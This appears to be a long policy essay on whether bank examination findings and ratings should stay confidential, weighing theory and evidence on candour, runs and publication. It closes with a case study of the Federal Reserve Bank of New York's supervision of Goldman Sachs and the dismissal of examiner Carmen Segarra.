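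Examiners can demand any document and question any employee, and lying to them is a crime, so the candour argument has to be about what a bank volunteers. An examiner can't demand a memo that nobody wrote or ask about a worry that nobody has mentioned. The argument is strongest for the "soft" information that distinguishes supervision from rules, and weakest for facts that examiners can check for themselves, such as how many borrowers are behind on their payments.

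In *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (2008), Edward Simpson Prescott, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, argued that publishing supervisory findings would make them less accurate, because a bank that expects the market to hear what it tells its supervisor has more reason to distort it. Proposals to publish the findings usually assume that they would stay the same. If they became less accurate, investors would gain less than they hoped, and the supervisor would know less than before.

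Here is how this could happen, with invented numbers. A bank discovers a fault that its examiners have missed. If it reports the fault, it will lose 3 through repairs and a lower grade. If it keeps quiet, there is a 40% chance that the examiners will find the fault anyway and impose a loss of 10. The bank reports the fault because keeping quiet would lose it 4 on average.

If the supervisor instead publishes whatever it learns, the bad news costs the bank another 2 because its lenders charge more. Owning up now costs 5, while silence carries a 40% chance of losing 12, an expected cost of 4.8. The bank therefore hides a fault it would have disclosed under secrecy, and 60% of the time neither the supervisor nor the public finds out.

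The supervisor could respond by punishing concealment more heavily or detecting it more often. If heavier punishment raised the bank's loss from being caught from 10 to 12, before the market's reaction added another 2, the expected loss from silence would be 40% of 14, or 5.6, and the bank would again admit the problem. The argument therefore holds only if supervisors can't easily raise penalties or catch more concealment, which is plausible for a manager's private doubts but much less so for a falsified loan file.

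The case for secrecy also assumes that banks are reasonably candid with examiners now. Secrecy removes one reason to hide a problem, but a bad rating still raises a bank's insurance premium and can block its expansion. A bank might therefore hide a problem from its examiners even if it were certain that nobody else would hear of it.

Banks must also believe that the agencies can keep information secret. Hackers gained access to highly sensitive information at the OCC, which notified Congress of the incident in 2025. Bloomberg reported that April that JPMorgan Chase and BNY had reduced the information they sent the OCC electronically. This is some evidence that banks share less when they doubt an agency can keep information secret. But the two banks were worried about hackers, and a bank with that worry would not necessarily share less with examiners who published a grade once a year. ABA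 Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026) describes how the three agencies jointly tried to restore trust in July 2026. They promised to tell banks about any material breach involving CSI within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevented them. The text is in Federal Reserve (2026).

### Frankness from examiners

Secrecy may also make examiners more willing to criticise. An examiner who thinks a bank's chief executive is not up to the job can say so in a confidential report and risk little more than an angry meeting. If the report were public, the same sentence might lead to a lawsuit, a fall in the share price or a bank run. The examiner's superiors would want proof of every claim, and lawyers would soften the wording. The OCC warns that uncontrolled disclosure would "chill" its ability to give banks meaningful criticism.

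Confidentiality matters most for early criticism. Examiners are supposed to act while a weakness is still small, when the evidence for it is also thin. An agency that published everything might wait until it was certain, and by then the loans would have gone bad. An agency that works in private can raise a doubt, hear the bank's answer and drop the matter if the answer is good.

The argument assumes that examiners would hold back mainly for fear of public consequences. An examiner may also stay silent to avoid a quarrel with the bank, or because a superior would rather not have one, and secrecy makes this easier because no outsider can compare what the examiner knew with what the examiner wrote. How frank examiners are in private is an empirical question, but secrecy makes it hard to study.

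### Runs on solvent banks

The most serious argument for secrecy is that publishing a poor grade could destroy a bank that would otherwise survive. For example, a bank might have 20 in cash and 80 in loans, all of which borrowers will eventually repay, and owe its depositors 90. It is solvent because its assets exceed its debts by 10.

A bank has 20 in cash and loans worth 80, and it owes depositors 90. Examiners give it a composite rating of 3, which means they think failure is unlikely, and somebody publishes the rating. Alarmed depositors ask for their money. The bank pays out its cash and then has to sell its loans quickly. Buyers can't tell the good loans from the bad, so they offer only 80% of what the loans are worth. Selling them all raises 64, which brings the total to 84. The bank can't repay all its depositors now, although it could have done so over time.

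Each depositor's choice depends on what the others do. Suppose depositors withdraw 60. The bank uses its 20 in cash and sells loans worth 50 to raise the other 40. It now has loans worth 30 and owes the remaining depositors 30, so they will still get their money back, though the shareholders have lost everything. If withdrawals go above 60, those who wait will lose money. A depositor who expects a big run should therefore join it, even if the bank was sound before the run began. In Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig's classic account, *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983), the same bank can survive or collapse depending on what depositors expect of one another. A published grade could set off a run because every depositor sees it at the same moment and knows that the others have seen it too.

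The argument depends heavily on the discount. If the bank could sell its loans for 87.5% of their value, it would raise 70 and could repay everyone. The Federal Reserve could achieve the same result by lending the bank 70 against its loans. Deposit insurance also helps. If 60 of the 90 in deposits is insured and stays in the bank, only 30 can run. The bank sells loans worth 12.5 to raise the last 10 and is left with loans of 67.5 against deposits of 60, so it survives. The danger is greatest at banks whose depositors are mostly uninsured, such as Silicon Valley Bank, where uninsured money made up more than 90% of deposits.

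This argument also depends on the bank in the example being solvent. If its loans were worth only 60, it would have assets of 80 and debts of 90, and secrecy would not make up the difference. It would give the managers time to gamble on a recovery and well-connected depositors time to withdraw all their money, leaving the loss to the insurance fund and the remaining depositors. Supervisors would like to keep the secrets of solvent banks and act quickly against insolvent ones, but in a crisis they often can't tell them apart.

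The model also does not establish that a rating of 3 would frighten anyone. Depositors might not be worried by it, especially if they saw ratings every year and learned that most banks with a 3 recover. The cases in which agencies have published their findings are better evidence of how depositors would react than any calculation.

### Safe money and secret keeping

Under the run argument, secrecy is protection in an emergency. In *Banks as Secret Keepers* (2017), Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton, Bengt Holmström and Guillermo Ordoñez go further and argue that secrecy is part of what banks are for. People want money that is worth the same amount whenever they need to spend it. Banks provide it by investing in risky loans while keeping detailed information about those loans from depositors.

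In a simplified example, a loan will pay either 120 or 80 in a year, with equal probability, so it is worth 100 on average. A household has put its savings into the loan and must pay a builder 100 in six months. If the borrower's prospects become public before then, the household's claim will sell for either 120 or 80, and half the time the household won't be able to pay the builder in full. If nobody knows how the borrower is doing, a new saver will pay 100 for the claim, and the builder will get the full amount. In the theory, the bank arranges this exchange by using new deposits to repay old ones. Publishing the news doesn't change the claim's average value, but it makes the claim useless as money.

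The secret must also be worth less than it would cost to uncover. A new saver who could learn the truth in advance would refuse the bad claim and buy the good one at a profit of 20. Since the claim is good half the time, the information is worth 10. Savers won't investigate if it costs more than that. If it costs less, some will, unless the bank makes investigating unprofitable by promising its depositors less. A published examination report would give everyone much of that information for free.

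The example assumes that the loan already exists and that news can't improve it. Real banks make new loans every day, and depositors who could see that a bank was lending badly might withdraw their money before it lent more. Secrecy removes that discipline. The theory also applies less well to insured deposits, which keep their full value whatever the news. It applies best to large uninsured deposits and to short-term lending between financial firms.

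Even where the theory applies, somebody still has to check the loans in private on the depositors' behalf, and the depositors have to trust that person without seeing the results.

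## The case for publishing examination findings

Hamid Mehran, a financial economist, and Chester Spatt, a finance professor at Carnegie Mellon University, think the public has trusted examiners too much. In *How Bank Regulation and Supervision Can Weaken Financial Stability* (2024), a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they argue that supervisors should disclose their worries about a bank while the bank is still healthy enough to act on them. A later post, *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings*, extends the argument to ratings.

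### What publication is meant to do

Mehran and Spatt expect publication to work largely by giving managers a reason to fix faults before findings become public, much as banks already prepare for published stress tests. If managers don't fix a fault, shareholders can press them to do so, or a stronger bank can buy theirs before the losses grow. At present, a buyer may take on risks that only the examiners knew about.

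Publication would also give analysts more reason to investigate banks. Mehran and Spatt cite research finding that analysts had less incentive to produce information about banks when the industry was doing badly, because they expected regulators to step in. An analyst who saw a supervisory rating of 4 for a bank with healthy-looking accounts would want to know why.

Mehran and Spatt also object to secrecy as unfair. A bank can sell new shares to the public while its supervisors know that it is in worse shape than the buyers think. Mehran and Spatt compare the supervisors to underwriters propping up the share price.

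Finally, publication would let the public judge supervisors before a bank fails. Supervisors told Mehran and Spatt that fear of being wrong can delay a downgrade for several quarters or longer, even when a bank is clearly in poor condition. An examiner without overwhelming evidence expects a challenge from the bank, and perhaps from senior officials at the regional Reserve Bank. At a large bank, supervisors may warn of a downgrade, sometimes more than once, instead of making it. These accounts come from private conversations and can't be checked, though they are consistent with how slowly the large New York firms fixed their problems. If ratings were public, outsiders would notice a late downgrade and the agency would have to explain it.

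Mehran and Spatt's proposal covers only normal times. They leave open what supervisors should disclose in a crisis, and they take no position on exactly what to publish before one. The lack of a crisis policy is a problem because an agency that published ratings every year would frighten depositors if it stopped during a crisis.

### Who notices a lenient supervisor

A bank that thinks its examiner is too strict knows what the examiner demanded. It can complain to the examiner's superiors, go to court or ask a friendly member of Congress for help. When an examiner is too lenient, nobody outside is likely to know. Tarullo calls this a "decided asymmetry" and contrasts banking with other regulation. People living near a factory often notice dirty air or water fairly quickly, and workers notice at least some of the hazards that lax inspectors miss. A flaw in a bank's risk model may do no visible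 harm until a shock arrives years later.

Senior officials inside the agencies hear banks' complaints about strictness but seldom learn what an examiner overlooked. If these complaints have any effect, they push supervision towards leniency, even when no examiner has been captured. Agency heads can also relax supervision without announcing it, which Tarullo calls "stealth deregulation".

Secrecy can hide excessive supervision too. In a letter to the agencies, Republican Senator Hagerty (2026) describes how the FDIC told banks to "pause" or "refrain from providing" services involving digital assets. The FDIC had labelled its letters CSI, so the banks could not publish them or easily alert Congress. In American Banker's *Leaks reignite debate over banks' confidential supervisory information*, banks and their allies complain more broadly that confidentiality lets examiners wield unchecked power.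 The asymmetry is therefore weaker than it first looks, but it remains because a silenced bank at least knows that it has a grievance.

Information also does not always produce market discipline. Tarullo points out that analysts knew about Silicon Valley Bank's large losses on long-term bonds but had no particular motive to raise them with its supervisors. Most of the bank's large uninsured depositors seemed unconcerned until it announced that it needed capital, and then they rushed to withdraw their money. This does not look like the steady market pressure that Mehran and Spatt hope for.

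### What happened when orders became public

In 1985 the FDIC proposed to publish its enforcement orders. Banks warned of runs, only 57 of 768 comment letters supported the idea, and the proposal stalled. Four years later, during a banking crisis, Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, which required the agencies to publish final orders from August 1989. A 1990 law extended this requirement to written agreements, which some banks could otherwise have negotiated to avoid publicity.

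A published order comes close to revealing a bank's rating. Of the 2,398 formal safety-and-soundness actions the FDIC took between 1980 and 1995, 89% were against banks with one of the two worst ratings. The figure appears in *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis* (Jordan, Peek and Rosengren, 1999), a study of 35 publicly traded holding companies that announced orders between 1989 and 1994.

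Jordan and colleagues compared each company's share price in the three days around the first news of its order with the price predicted from how its shares usually moved with the market. Shares fell by about 5% on average and had not recovered a month later. Total deposits fell by only 1.7% in the quarter of the announcement, but large time deposits, the kind most likely to exceed the insurance limit, fell by 10.3%. Three companies lost more than a tenth of their deposits, one of them mainly because its biggest depositor left for an unrelated reason.

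Investors also seem to have distinguished between banks. Shares fell by 8.4% at the four companies that had reported no quarterly loss in the previous year, but by a statistically insignificant 1.4% at the nine that had reported three quarterly losses. After the first announcements in New England, rival banks with the most commercial property lending lost 6.1% of their share value, while those with the least barely moved. Each of these two groups had only seven banks, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern looks more like investors using information than panicking.

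*Do depositors care about enforcement actions?* (2000), a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis working paper, found even less reaction. It compared deposits and interest rates at banks named in 87 Federal Reserve announcements with those at similar banks, and found no unusual withdrawals or higher borrowing costs. This eases the concern that disclosure causes runs, but it also weakens the argument that disclosure leads depositors to discipline banks.

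Neither study could compare a published order with a secret one, but Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy could in *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (2019). When an agency lifted an old order after 1989, it published a termination notice that named the bank and gave the date of the original order. Kleymenova and Tomy used these notices to identify banks that had been under secret orders before the law changed. Their sample ran from 1985 to 1997 and included 1,105 banks that received orders.

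Deposits fell by between 3.2% and 7% more after a public order than after a secret one, depending on how the banks were matched. In a separate comparison of banks under public orders with similar banks that had no order, uninsured deposits fell by about 25% and insured deposits by 15%, but this comparison mixes the effect of publication with the effects of the order itself and the problems that led to it.

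Most of the money stayed in the banking system. In *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility*, Kleymenova and Tomy trace it mainly to other banks in the same and surrounding counties, and find that deposits returned in the years after the order ended. Martin, Puri and Ufier (2018), in *Deposit Inflows and Outflows in Failing Banks*, used daily account records from one distressed bank and found that uninsured depositors left after bad regulatory news while new insured deposits came in. Quarterly totals like those in the 1999 study can therefore look stable even as uninsured depositors leave.

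In the 2019 draft, capital ratios at banks under public orders rose by about 0.4 percentage points, and bad assets shrank by 0.7 points, relative to banks under secret orders. But banks under public orders were also 36–45% more likely to fail, and failed nearly nine months sooner, according to Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny*, which reports a later version of the research. More and earlier failures are welcome if the banks were already insolvent but not if some could have recovered, and the failure figures alone don't show which was the case.

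### How supervisors responded

Publication seems to have changed the supervisors as well. In the 2019 draft, a bank with given finances was about five times as likely to receive an order once orders were public. Part of that increase may be an artefact, because a secret order that ended before August 1989 left no published notice. Kleymenova and Tomy limited the problem by going back only four years, since orders typically last two to four, and later added some orders from 1983 and 1984 that they found in the National Archives. The 1989 law also raised penalties, and the savings and loan crisis was under way, but their 2021 working paper reports that the results hold after checks for the crisis and other changes around that time.

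Newspaper circulation provides better evidence that publicity itself mattered. The law applied everywhere, but after it took effect regulators became 40% more likely to issue orders in counties with high news circulation, and acted 31% faster there. Those counties may differ in other ways, but it is hard to see why a banking crisis or a higher fine would have sped up regulators most there.

It is unclear whether publication improved the orders, which became 46% longer, contained more boilerplate, and required another 5.5 years of education to understand. Regulators also relied more on publicly available data. Before orders were published, a bank at the 75th percentile of capital was almost as likely to receive one as a bank at the 25th, but afterward it was only 55% as likely. An order based on a weak capital ratio is easy to defend in public, but supervisors are supposed to find the problems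 that capital ratios miss. *Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022), the version published in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, keeps the main findings that regulators issued more orders, acted earlier and relied more on public signals.

### Published stress tests

Stress tests estimate how much each large bank would lose in a hypothetical recession. In May 2009 the Federal Reserve published results for the 19 largest holding companies and told ten of them to add a total of about $75 billion in capital. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010), Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino found that investors had largely worked out which companies would need capital, but not how much. Those that needed more than expected lost value. No run followed, but the Treasury had promised capital to any company that could not raise it privately.

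Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner studied the later tests as well in *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (2017). They found that the test results moved share prices and trading volumes, and saw no sign that analysts did less work of their own. This modestly supports Mehran and Spatt's argument, which depends on published findings encouraging private research, or at least not replacing it.

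The candour argument applies less to stress tests, which depend mostly on data and a model, than to routine annual examinations. *The costs and benefits of bank supervisory disclosure* draws a similar distinction.

### Why ratings may be different

Investors often already know that banks under enforcement orders are weak. *Supervising Failing Banks* (2026) shows that failing banks are commonly already under public orders. *How Do Banking Supervisors Deal with Failing Banks?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026) suggests that supervisors also make troubled banks recognise potential losses, so some of what examiners find reaches the public through the banks' accounts. A complete list of ratings, by contrast, would mostly cover banks with no obvious problem. The nearest equivalent in the 1999 study is the four companies that had reported no losses, and their shares fell the most.

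Most depositors may not have heard about the orders, either. The press covered only about 10% of those in Kleymenova and Tomy's sample. A list of every bank's grade would be national news, and depositors can now move money much faster than they could in 1990. Silicon Valley Bank lost more than $40 billion in deposits in one day.

Mehran and Spatt reply that recent leaks caused no runs. In 2023 the press reported confidential actions against seven named banks, and in 2024 a leak revealed that the OCC had given 11 of 22 large banks a rating of 3 for operational risk and governance. The 2024 leak is weak evidence about the effect of publishing named ratings, because depositors couldn't tell which banks had received a 3. The 2023 leak is more relevant, but Mehran and Spatt had not examined what happened to the seven banks' share and bond prices. There is some evidence that depositors respond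 to milder news than a poor rating. *Disciplining Banks through Disclosure* (2025) found that banks lost uninsured deposits after the federal consumer bureau published complaints about them, and responded by offering higher rates.

Depositors might get used to poor grades if they saw them every year, but nobody knows how many frightening first years that would take.

### What examiners miss or leave unwritten

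Tarullo doubts that publication would help much because supervisors often fail by not seeing a problem, and an agency can't publish what it has not found. Mehran and Spatt concede that full disclosure most likely would not have saved Silicon Valley Bank, since the supervisors' assessments were inadequate. Publication could do harm in such a case if a good grade reassured depositors who would otherwise have examined the bank more closely. Publication would help more where examiners see the problem and hesitate, the failure that Mehran and Spatt's informants described.

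Tarullo also expects that supervisors who had to publish their findings would communicate more informally with banks. An examiner could raise a concern by phone and leave it out of the report. The agencies and any later investigators would then have a poorer record.

The evidence from 1989 is mixed on whether publicity pushes regulators into private channels. They issued more orders once orders were public, so they did not simply retreat from public action. But an order has legal force that a telephone call lacks, and a supervisor who needs that force has to accept the publicity. Supervisors can more easily leave a critical sentence out of an examination report. The growth of boilerplate suggests that officials do write differently for an audience, and nobody has counted the private conversations between supervisors and banks.

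### Designs between secrecy and publication

Several arrangements would let outsiders check supervisors without publishing every current rating.

| Design | Who sees findings about a named bank | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release after a fixed delay | Everyone, some years later | Whether grades anticipated later losses | The officials responsible may have left |
| Release after failure | Everyone, once the bank has closed | What examiners knew and did | Leaves out the banks that supervision saved |
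| Aggregate statistics | Nobody outside the agencies | Trends in grades and repair times | Can't separate leniency from better banks |
| Congress, when a bank chooses | Members the bank selects | Excessive supervision | No bank will report leniency |
| Congress, when Congress chooses | A few committee leaders | Errors in both directions | Leaks and political favours |
| Independent reviewer | The reviewer | Errors in both directions | Depends on what examiners wrote down |

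The 25-year delay in the FDIC and OCC proposals is long enough to protect almost anyone, including the supervisors. A one-year delay might be too short to protect anyone, because bad ratings tend to last. Since orders usually take two to four years to resolve, a delay of about five years would outlast most problems and still let the public judge fairly recent policy.

Some supervisory information already becomes public after a bank fails. When a failure costs the deposit insurance fund more than $50 million, the law requires the inspector general of the bank's regulator to review how the regulator supervised the bank. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve went further and released many of its supervisory documents on the bank. Tarullo warns that such reviews favour criticism, because readers already know that the bank failed, and that they contain little about the discussions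 among supervisors. Releasing the files of similar banks that survived would allow a fairer comparison.

Publishing aggregate statistics carries the least risk. The FDIC publishes a quarterly count of banks rated 4 or 5 without naming them, and the New York Fed economists' figures on unresolved MRAs show that a few totals can reveal a lot. But the number of poor ratings can fall without banks improving, as happened when the Federal Reserve loosened its definition of "well managed".

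Hagerty's request would let each bank choose whether to share its CSI with Congress and the Treasury Secretary. This would help a bank that an agency had silenced, but it would worsen Tarullo's asymmetry, because no bank would submit proof that its examiner had been too lenient. FedFin's *Senate Presses Fed Transparency, Accountability* describes a bill from Senators Thom Tillis, Elizabeth Warren and seven colleagues that would instead let the leaders of both parties on the two banking committees review confidential supervisory data. They could ask about a bank that had not complained. The Congressional Research Service notes that congressional access could expose the data, and that Congress has created safeguards for its access to other sensitive material, such as classified intelligence.

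An independent reviewer could draw a random sample of examination files, regrade the banks without seeing the original ratings, and publish how often the two sets of grades disagreed and in which direction. This would test for both harshness and leniency without naming any bank. The reviewer would need experienced examiners, who would probably come from the agencies or the banks. The review would also miss any warning given only by telephone.

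### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The two sides disagree about effects that researchers could measure. An agency could release composite ratings after a delay, starting with randomly chosen banks, and compare those banks with the rest. If the chosen banks began reporting fewer of their own problems to examiners, that would support Prescott's prediction about candour. The fear of runs would look justified if uninsured depositors fled banks that later proved sound. Earlier downgrades would support Mehran and Spatt's case, provided they were accurate. An independent reviewer would have to check their accuracy, since an examiner anxious about criticism might downgrade too many banks.

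The agencies could run an easier test without any new policy by comparing deposits at the seven banks named in the 2023 leak with deposits at similar banks that the press did not name. The sample is small, but the leak named particular banks, and their depositors could move money quickly by mobile phone.

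## The charge of capture: the New York Fed and Goldman Sachs

Outsiders who ask why a supervisor held back usually have only private remarks to go on, but one case left far more evidence. Carmen Segarra, a New York Fed examiner stationed at Goldman Sachs, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings with the bank and with her own colleagues before the New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012. Her recordings can be compared with a confidential report that the New York Fed had commissioned three years earlier on its own failings.

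### Beim's report

In spring 2009 William Dudley, the New York Fed's president, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, why its supervisors had done so badly before the financial crisis and how they could do better. Beim had worked mostly as an investment banker from 1966 to 1990, as he told the Senate in *Testimony of David O. Beim* (2014). He had advised the New York Fed once before, in 1997, when he suggested that it monitor banks continuously instead of relying on one year-end examination.

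Dudley gave Beim a team of eight senior officials and let him question anyone. The results were to stay secret. According to ProPublica, the non-profit news organisation that later published Segarra's story with the radio programme *This American Life*, the team was emboldened because nobody expected the findings to get out. The agencies defend the secrecy of examination reports on the same grounds.

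The 27-page report described an institution that valued consensus too highly. Findings passed through several layers of managers, who softened them until everyone could agree. Examiners were afraid of making a mistake or contradicting a superior. Some people Beim's team spoke to thought supervisors had shown banks "excessive deference", and so had looked less hard for problems and followed them up less forcefully. One supervisor said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." Beim says senior officers asked him to remove this remark and that he refused.

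The report distinguished noticing a problem from acting on it, and described acting as harder. Officials had seen risks building before 2008 and sat through long presentations about them, but according to Beim, none of those meetings ended with anyone proposing what to do next.

It also described a rivalry between relationship managers, who worked at a bank and handled the New York Fed's dealings with it, and risk specialists, who came in to examine particular subjects. The specialists complained that relationship managers controlled access to "their" banks, and other examiners thought the managers deferred too much to the banks' executives.

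Beim recommended hiring people who would ask awkward questions, even at the risk of getting some "disruptive personalities". He also wanted managers to grade their staff on willingness to speak up and contradict the boss, and senior officials to keep telling everyone that speaking up was a duty.

Beim later told the Senate that the report consisted largely of the words of his eight colleagues and the people they interviewed, so it is hard to dismiss as an outsider's prejudice. But it is a collection of opinions, some of them about rival teams, given just after the financial crisis, when people wanted an explanation. Nobody counted how many findings managers had softened, or checked whether the original versions were right.

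Beim gave Dudley a draft and heard nothing more. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up to investigate the crisis, published the report among hundreds of other documents, and almost nobody noticed.

### An examiner inside the bank

The New York Fed hired Segarra, a lawyer with more than 13 years' experience in compliance, on 31 October 2011. She had worked at Citigroup and Société Générale. She arrived during a reorganisation based partly on Beim's advice. Specialists like her now worked inside the bank and ran their own examinations. The old relationship managers became "business-line specialists", who were supposed to study how the bank made its money.

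Segarra answered to both Johnathon Kim, who supervised the legal and compliance specialists, and Michael Silva, who led the New York Fed's team at Goldman. Nobody had clearly settled which group had final authority over an examination.

Silva had been on the staff team that helped Beim in 2009. He had joined the New York Fed in 1992 but had never worked as an examiner. On the recordings, he tells his team that he vomited in September 2008 when a run on money market funds seemed about to start and nobody knew how to respond. He also says he was disappointed that Goldman's executives had at first refused to help rescue another investment bank, Lehman Brothers. He told these stories so that his staff could push back if the memories were distorting his judgement. He does not sound in awe of Goldman, but someone that frightened of another panic might hesitate to destabilize a large bank.

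Within about a month of starting, Segarra was quarrelling with the business-line specialists, who questioned her meeting minutes. One disputed her account of what a Goldman executive had said. On 21 February 2012 Kim praised her knowledge and hard work but told her people thought she had "sharper elbows" than they liked. He said she used the word "definitely" too much and should save it for views her colleagues shared.

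Beim had warned against this kind of advice. But Kim's criticism had some basis. ProPublica acknowledges that on the recordings Segarra sometimes interrupts people, including her bosses, and can be brusque. A former colleague told its reporters that her questions were occasionally embarrassing but needed asking.

### The Santander transaction

At 3:54 p.m. on Friday 6 January 2012, Goldman emailed its on-site supervisors about a deal with Banco Santander, a large Spanish bank. The deal closed that Sunday.

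Santander had to meet a new capital requirement set by the European Banking Authority, an EU agency. A bank can do so by raising more capital or by getting rid of assets it must hold capital against. Santander transferred some of its shares in its Brazilian subsidiary to Goldman, which would return them after a few years. This helped Santander announce that it had met the requirement six months early. Silva put Goldman's fee at $40 million and thought Goldman could make hundreds of millions more by trading on the shares. Another New York Fed employee said Goldman was "getting paid to watch a briefcase".

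Silva called the deal "legal but shady" in one of the ProPublica audio clips, and in another he called it window dressing that artificially improved Santander's capital. But he told Segarra that the New York Fed's general counsel, who didn't want the Fed to claim powers it lacked, had "reined me in".

Segarra then found a clause that seemed to require Goldman to tell the New York Fed about the deal and obtain a "no objection". Silva knew he had never given one. He urged the team to question Goldman closely and said he wanted to keep its executives nervous. More than an hour into the meeting, he raised the clause. An executive answered that it was there for Goldman's benefit and did not require the firm to get approval. The supervisors moved on to other topics.

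Afterwards one examiner worried that they had pushed too hard. He did not want to discourage Goldman from disclosing similar deals in future, and suggested telling the firm not to mistake their curiosity for criticism. Segarra saw this as fear of upsetting a bank that was legally required to answer. But the examiner had a point, because Goldman had raised the deal without being asked. His remark is a small example of the candour argument for secrecy. It also shows a weakness in that argument, because a supervisor who won't act on what a bank volunteers gains little from hearing it.

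The deal had closed before the meeting, so the team could no longer ask Goldman to wait, but it still had other options. Dudley later agreed that a lawful transaction could damage a bank's reputation badly enough to justify stopping it. Someone could also have warned the European Banking Authority. The team instead spent weeks discussing a letter that would express concern but require nothing. Segarra pointed out that Goldman might not have made the anti-money-laundering checks that Federal Reserve guidance called for, which could have justified something stronger than a letter, but the group ignored her.

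ProPublica could not tell from the recordings whether the letter was ever sent. Silva was pleased with the result anyway. He told the team that he had "fussed at 'em pretty good" and that Goldman would think twice next time.

Dudley gave a fuller account at a Senate hearing in November 2014, the transcript of which the Senate Banking Committee published as *Improving Financial Institution Supervision* (2015). He said New York Fed lawyers had found the deal legal. Staff had contacted Spain's central bank, which did not object, and had concluded that any damage to Goldman's reputation would not threaten the firm. They had also told Goldman to make clear to Santander that the New York Fed had never approved the deal, and to show that Goldman had not implied such approval in other transactions. Dudley did not know whether anyone had contacted the European Banking Authority.

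If Dudley is right, the New York Fed did pursue the "no objection" clause after that meeting, though a listener would not guess this from the published recordings. But the result protected the New York Fed's own name and did nothing for investors who might think Santander was stronger than it was.

Senator Elizabeth Warren considered this a plain failure to act. Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think-tank, asked at the same hearing whether a supervisor should have an arbitrary power to forbid something the rules allow. The New York Fed was responsible for Goldman's safety, and it is hard to see how collecting a $40 million fee endangered Goldman. The New York Fed's lawyers may have kept to a narrow mandate because they thought the law required it, in which case capture isn't needed to explain the outcome.

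### The conflicts-of-interest policy

An investment bank has a conflict of interest if, for example, it advises a company on a sale while owning part of the buyer. Segarra spent nearly seven months examining how Goldman handled such conflicts. Kim told her to use SR 08-08, a 2008 guidance letter in which the Federal Reserve said large banking organisations should manage compliance across the whole firm. She had to decide whether, on 1 November 2011, Goldman had a comprehensive, firm-wide conflicts policy.

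Segarra had a good deal of evidence that it did not. In December a Goldman executive told examiners that there was "no one policy per se", according to minutes of the meeting. She had asked for each division's policy, and says it took two requests and several months to get them. In the documents that arrived in March, two divisions dated their first policy to December 2011, which was after the test date, and another division's policies were incomplete. In April she asked the executive in charge of conflicts whether Goldman had a definition of a conflict of interest, and was told it did not.

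That spring the legal and compliance specialists from several banks met to compare their conclusions. Segarra and another examiner present say that the group agreed with her about Goldman. Silva seems to have accepted her view too, since he says he was thinking of telling Goldman that it had no policy. Then, at a meeting in May that Segarra missed because she was ill, a business-line specialist pointed out that there was a policy on Goldman's website, in a section of its code of conduct. Silva wrote to Segarra that the section seemed to define conflicts, prohibit them and tell employees what to do.

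Segarra replied in effect that the guidance called for a framework covering the whole bank, with ways of measuring, monitoring and reporting conflicts, and that a few paragraphs in a code did not meet it. ProPublica showed the code to two people with experience examining banks' compliance, neither of whom would be named. Both said it would not qualify.

On 15 May Silva and his deputy, Michael Koh, spent about 40 minutes trying to change Segarra's mind. Silva said that her view was not "credible" and that the New York Fed's lawyers had decided Goldman did have a policy. He asked why they could not say that Goldman had the basic pieces of a policy and needed to improve it dramatically. Segarra offered to go through her evidence with anyone. She would not change her conclusion, but said that her superiors could overrule her after she had submitted it.

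The two sides disagreed less than it seemed, because a firm can have a policy on conflicts but lack a firm-wide policy that meets the guidance. Either finding could have led to an MRA requiring Goldman to write a better one. Saying that Goldman had "no policy" was the more serious criticism, and it may have been too strong without qualification. Saying that it had "pieces of a policy" was easier to defend and would have embarrassed Goldman less.

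Silva may have wanted to spare Goldman, or he may have been trying to get a strong criticism past his own superiors by wording it more cautiously. The second reading fits his remarks to Segarra. He told her that he would "lose this entire case" if she insisted, and that he had lost over Santander because he called that deal fraudulent and nobody took him seriously afterwards. Beim's report had described how getting findings past superiors weakens them, whatever anyone's motive.

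Dudley told the Senate that the question went up to a committee with members from outside New York, and that the committee agreed Goldman had a policy. He said Silva wanted Segarra to examine whether the policy was good. The New York Fed's letter to Goldman about that year's examination is confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the demand for dramatic improvement remained in it.

### The dismissal and the lawsuit

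Silva dismissed Segarra on 23 May, eight days after the meeting. She recorded that conversation as well. He told her that the New York Fed had lost confidence in her ability not to "substitute [her] own judgment for everyone else's".

The New York Fed says it dismissed her entirely for poor performance and not for raising concerns about any bank. Kim's warnings in February partly support this, since they came three months before the argument over the policy peaked. But many of the complaints arose from disputes about her examinations, and Kim had told her that he did not question her knowledge or her assessments. The New York Fed saw persuading colleagues as part of her job. An examiner who refuses to do this may be a poor colleague or a good examiner, and "poor performance" could describe either.

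Goldman said it had long taken a comprehensive approach to conflicts of interest, and cited Silva's email as proof that Segarra was "just plain wrong". It added that she had interviewed at the bank three times without getting a job. Segarra remembered four interviews and said she had applied to most of the big Wall Street banks.

Silva declined to comment, citing Segarra's lawsuit and the ban on disclosing confidential supervisory information (CSI). The same rules affected what Segarra could publish, and the New York Fed asked the court to remove parts of her complaint from public view because they contained CSI. The public therefore heard Segarra's recordings, while the people on them could say the law kept them from answering in detail.

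Segarra had sued the New York Fed, Silva, Koh and Kim in October 2013 under a federal law protecting whistleblowers at banking agencies. The law covers employees fired for providing information about gross mismanagement, a possible violation of a "law or regulation" or certain other wrongdoing. Judge Abrams of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed the case, *Carmen Segarra v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York et al*, in 2014.

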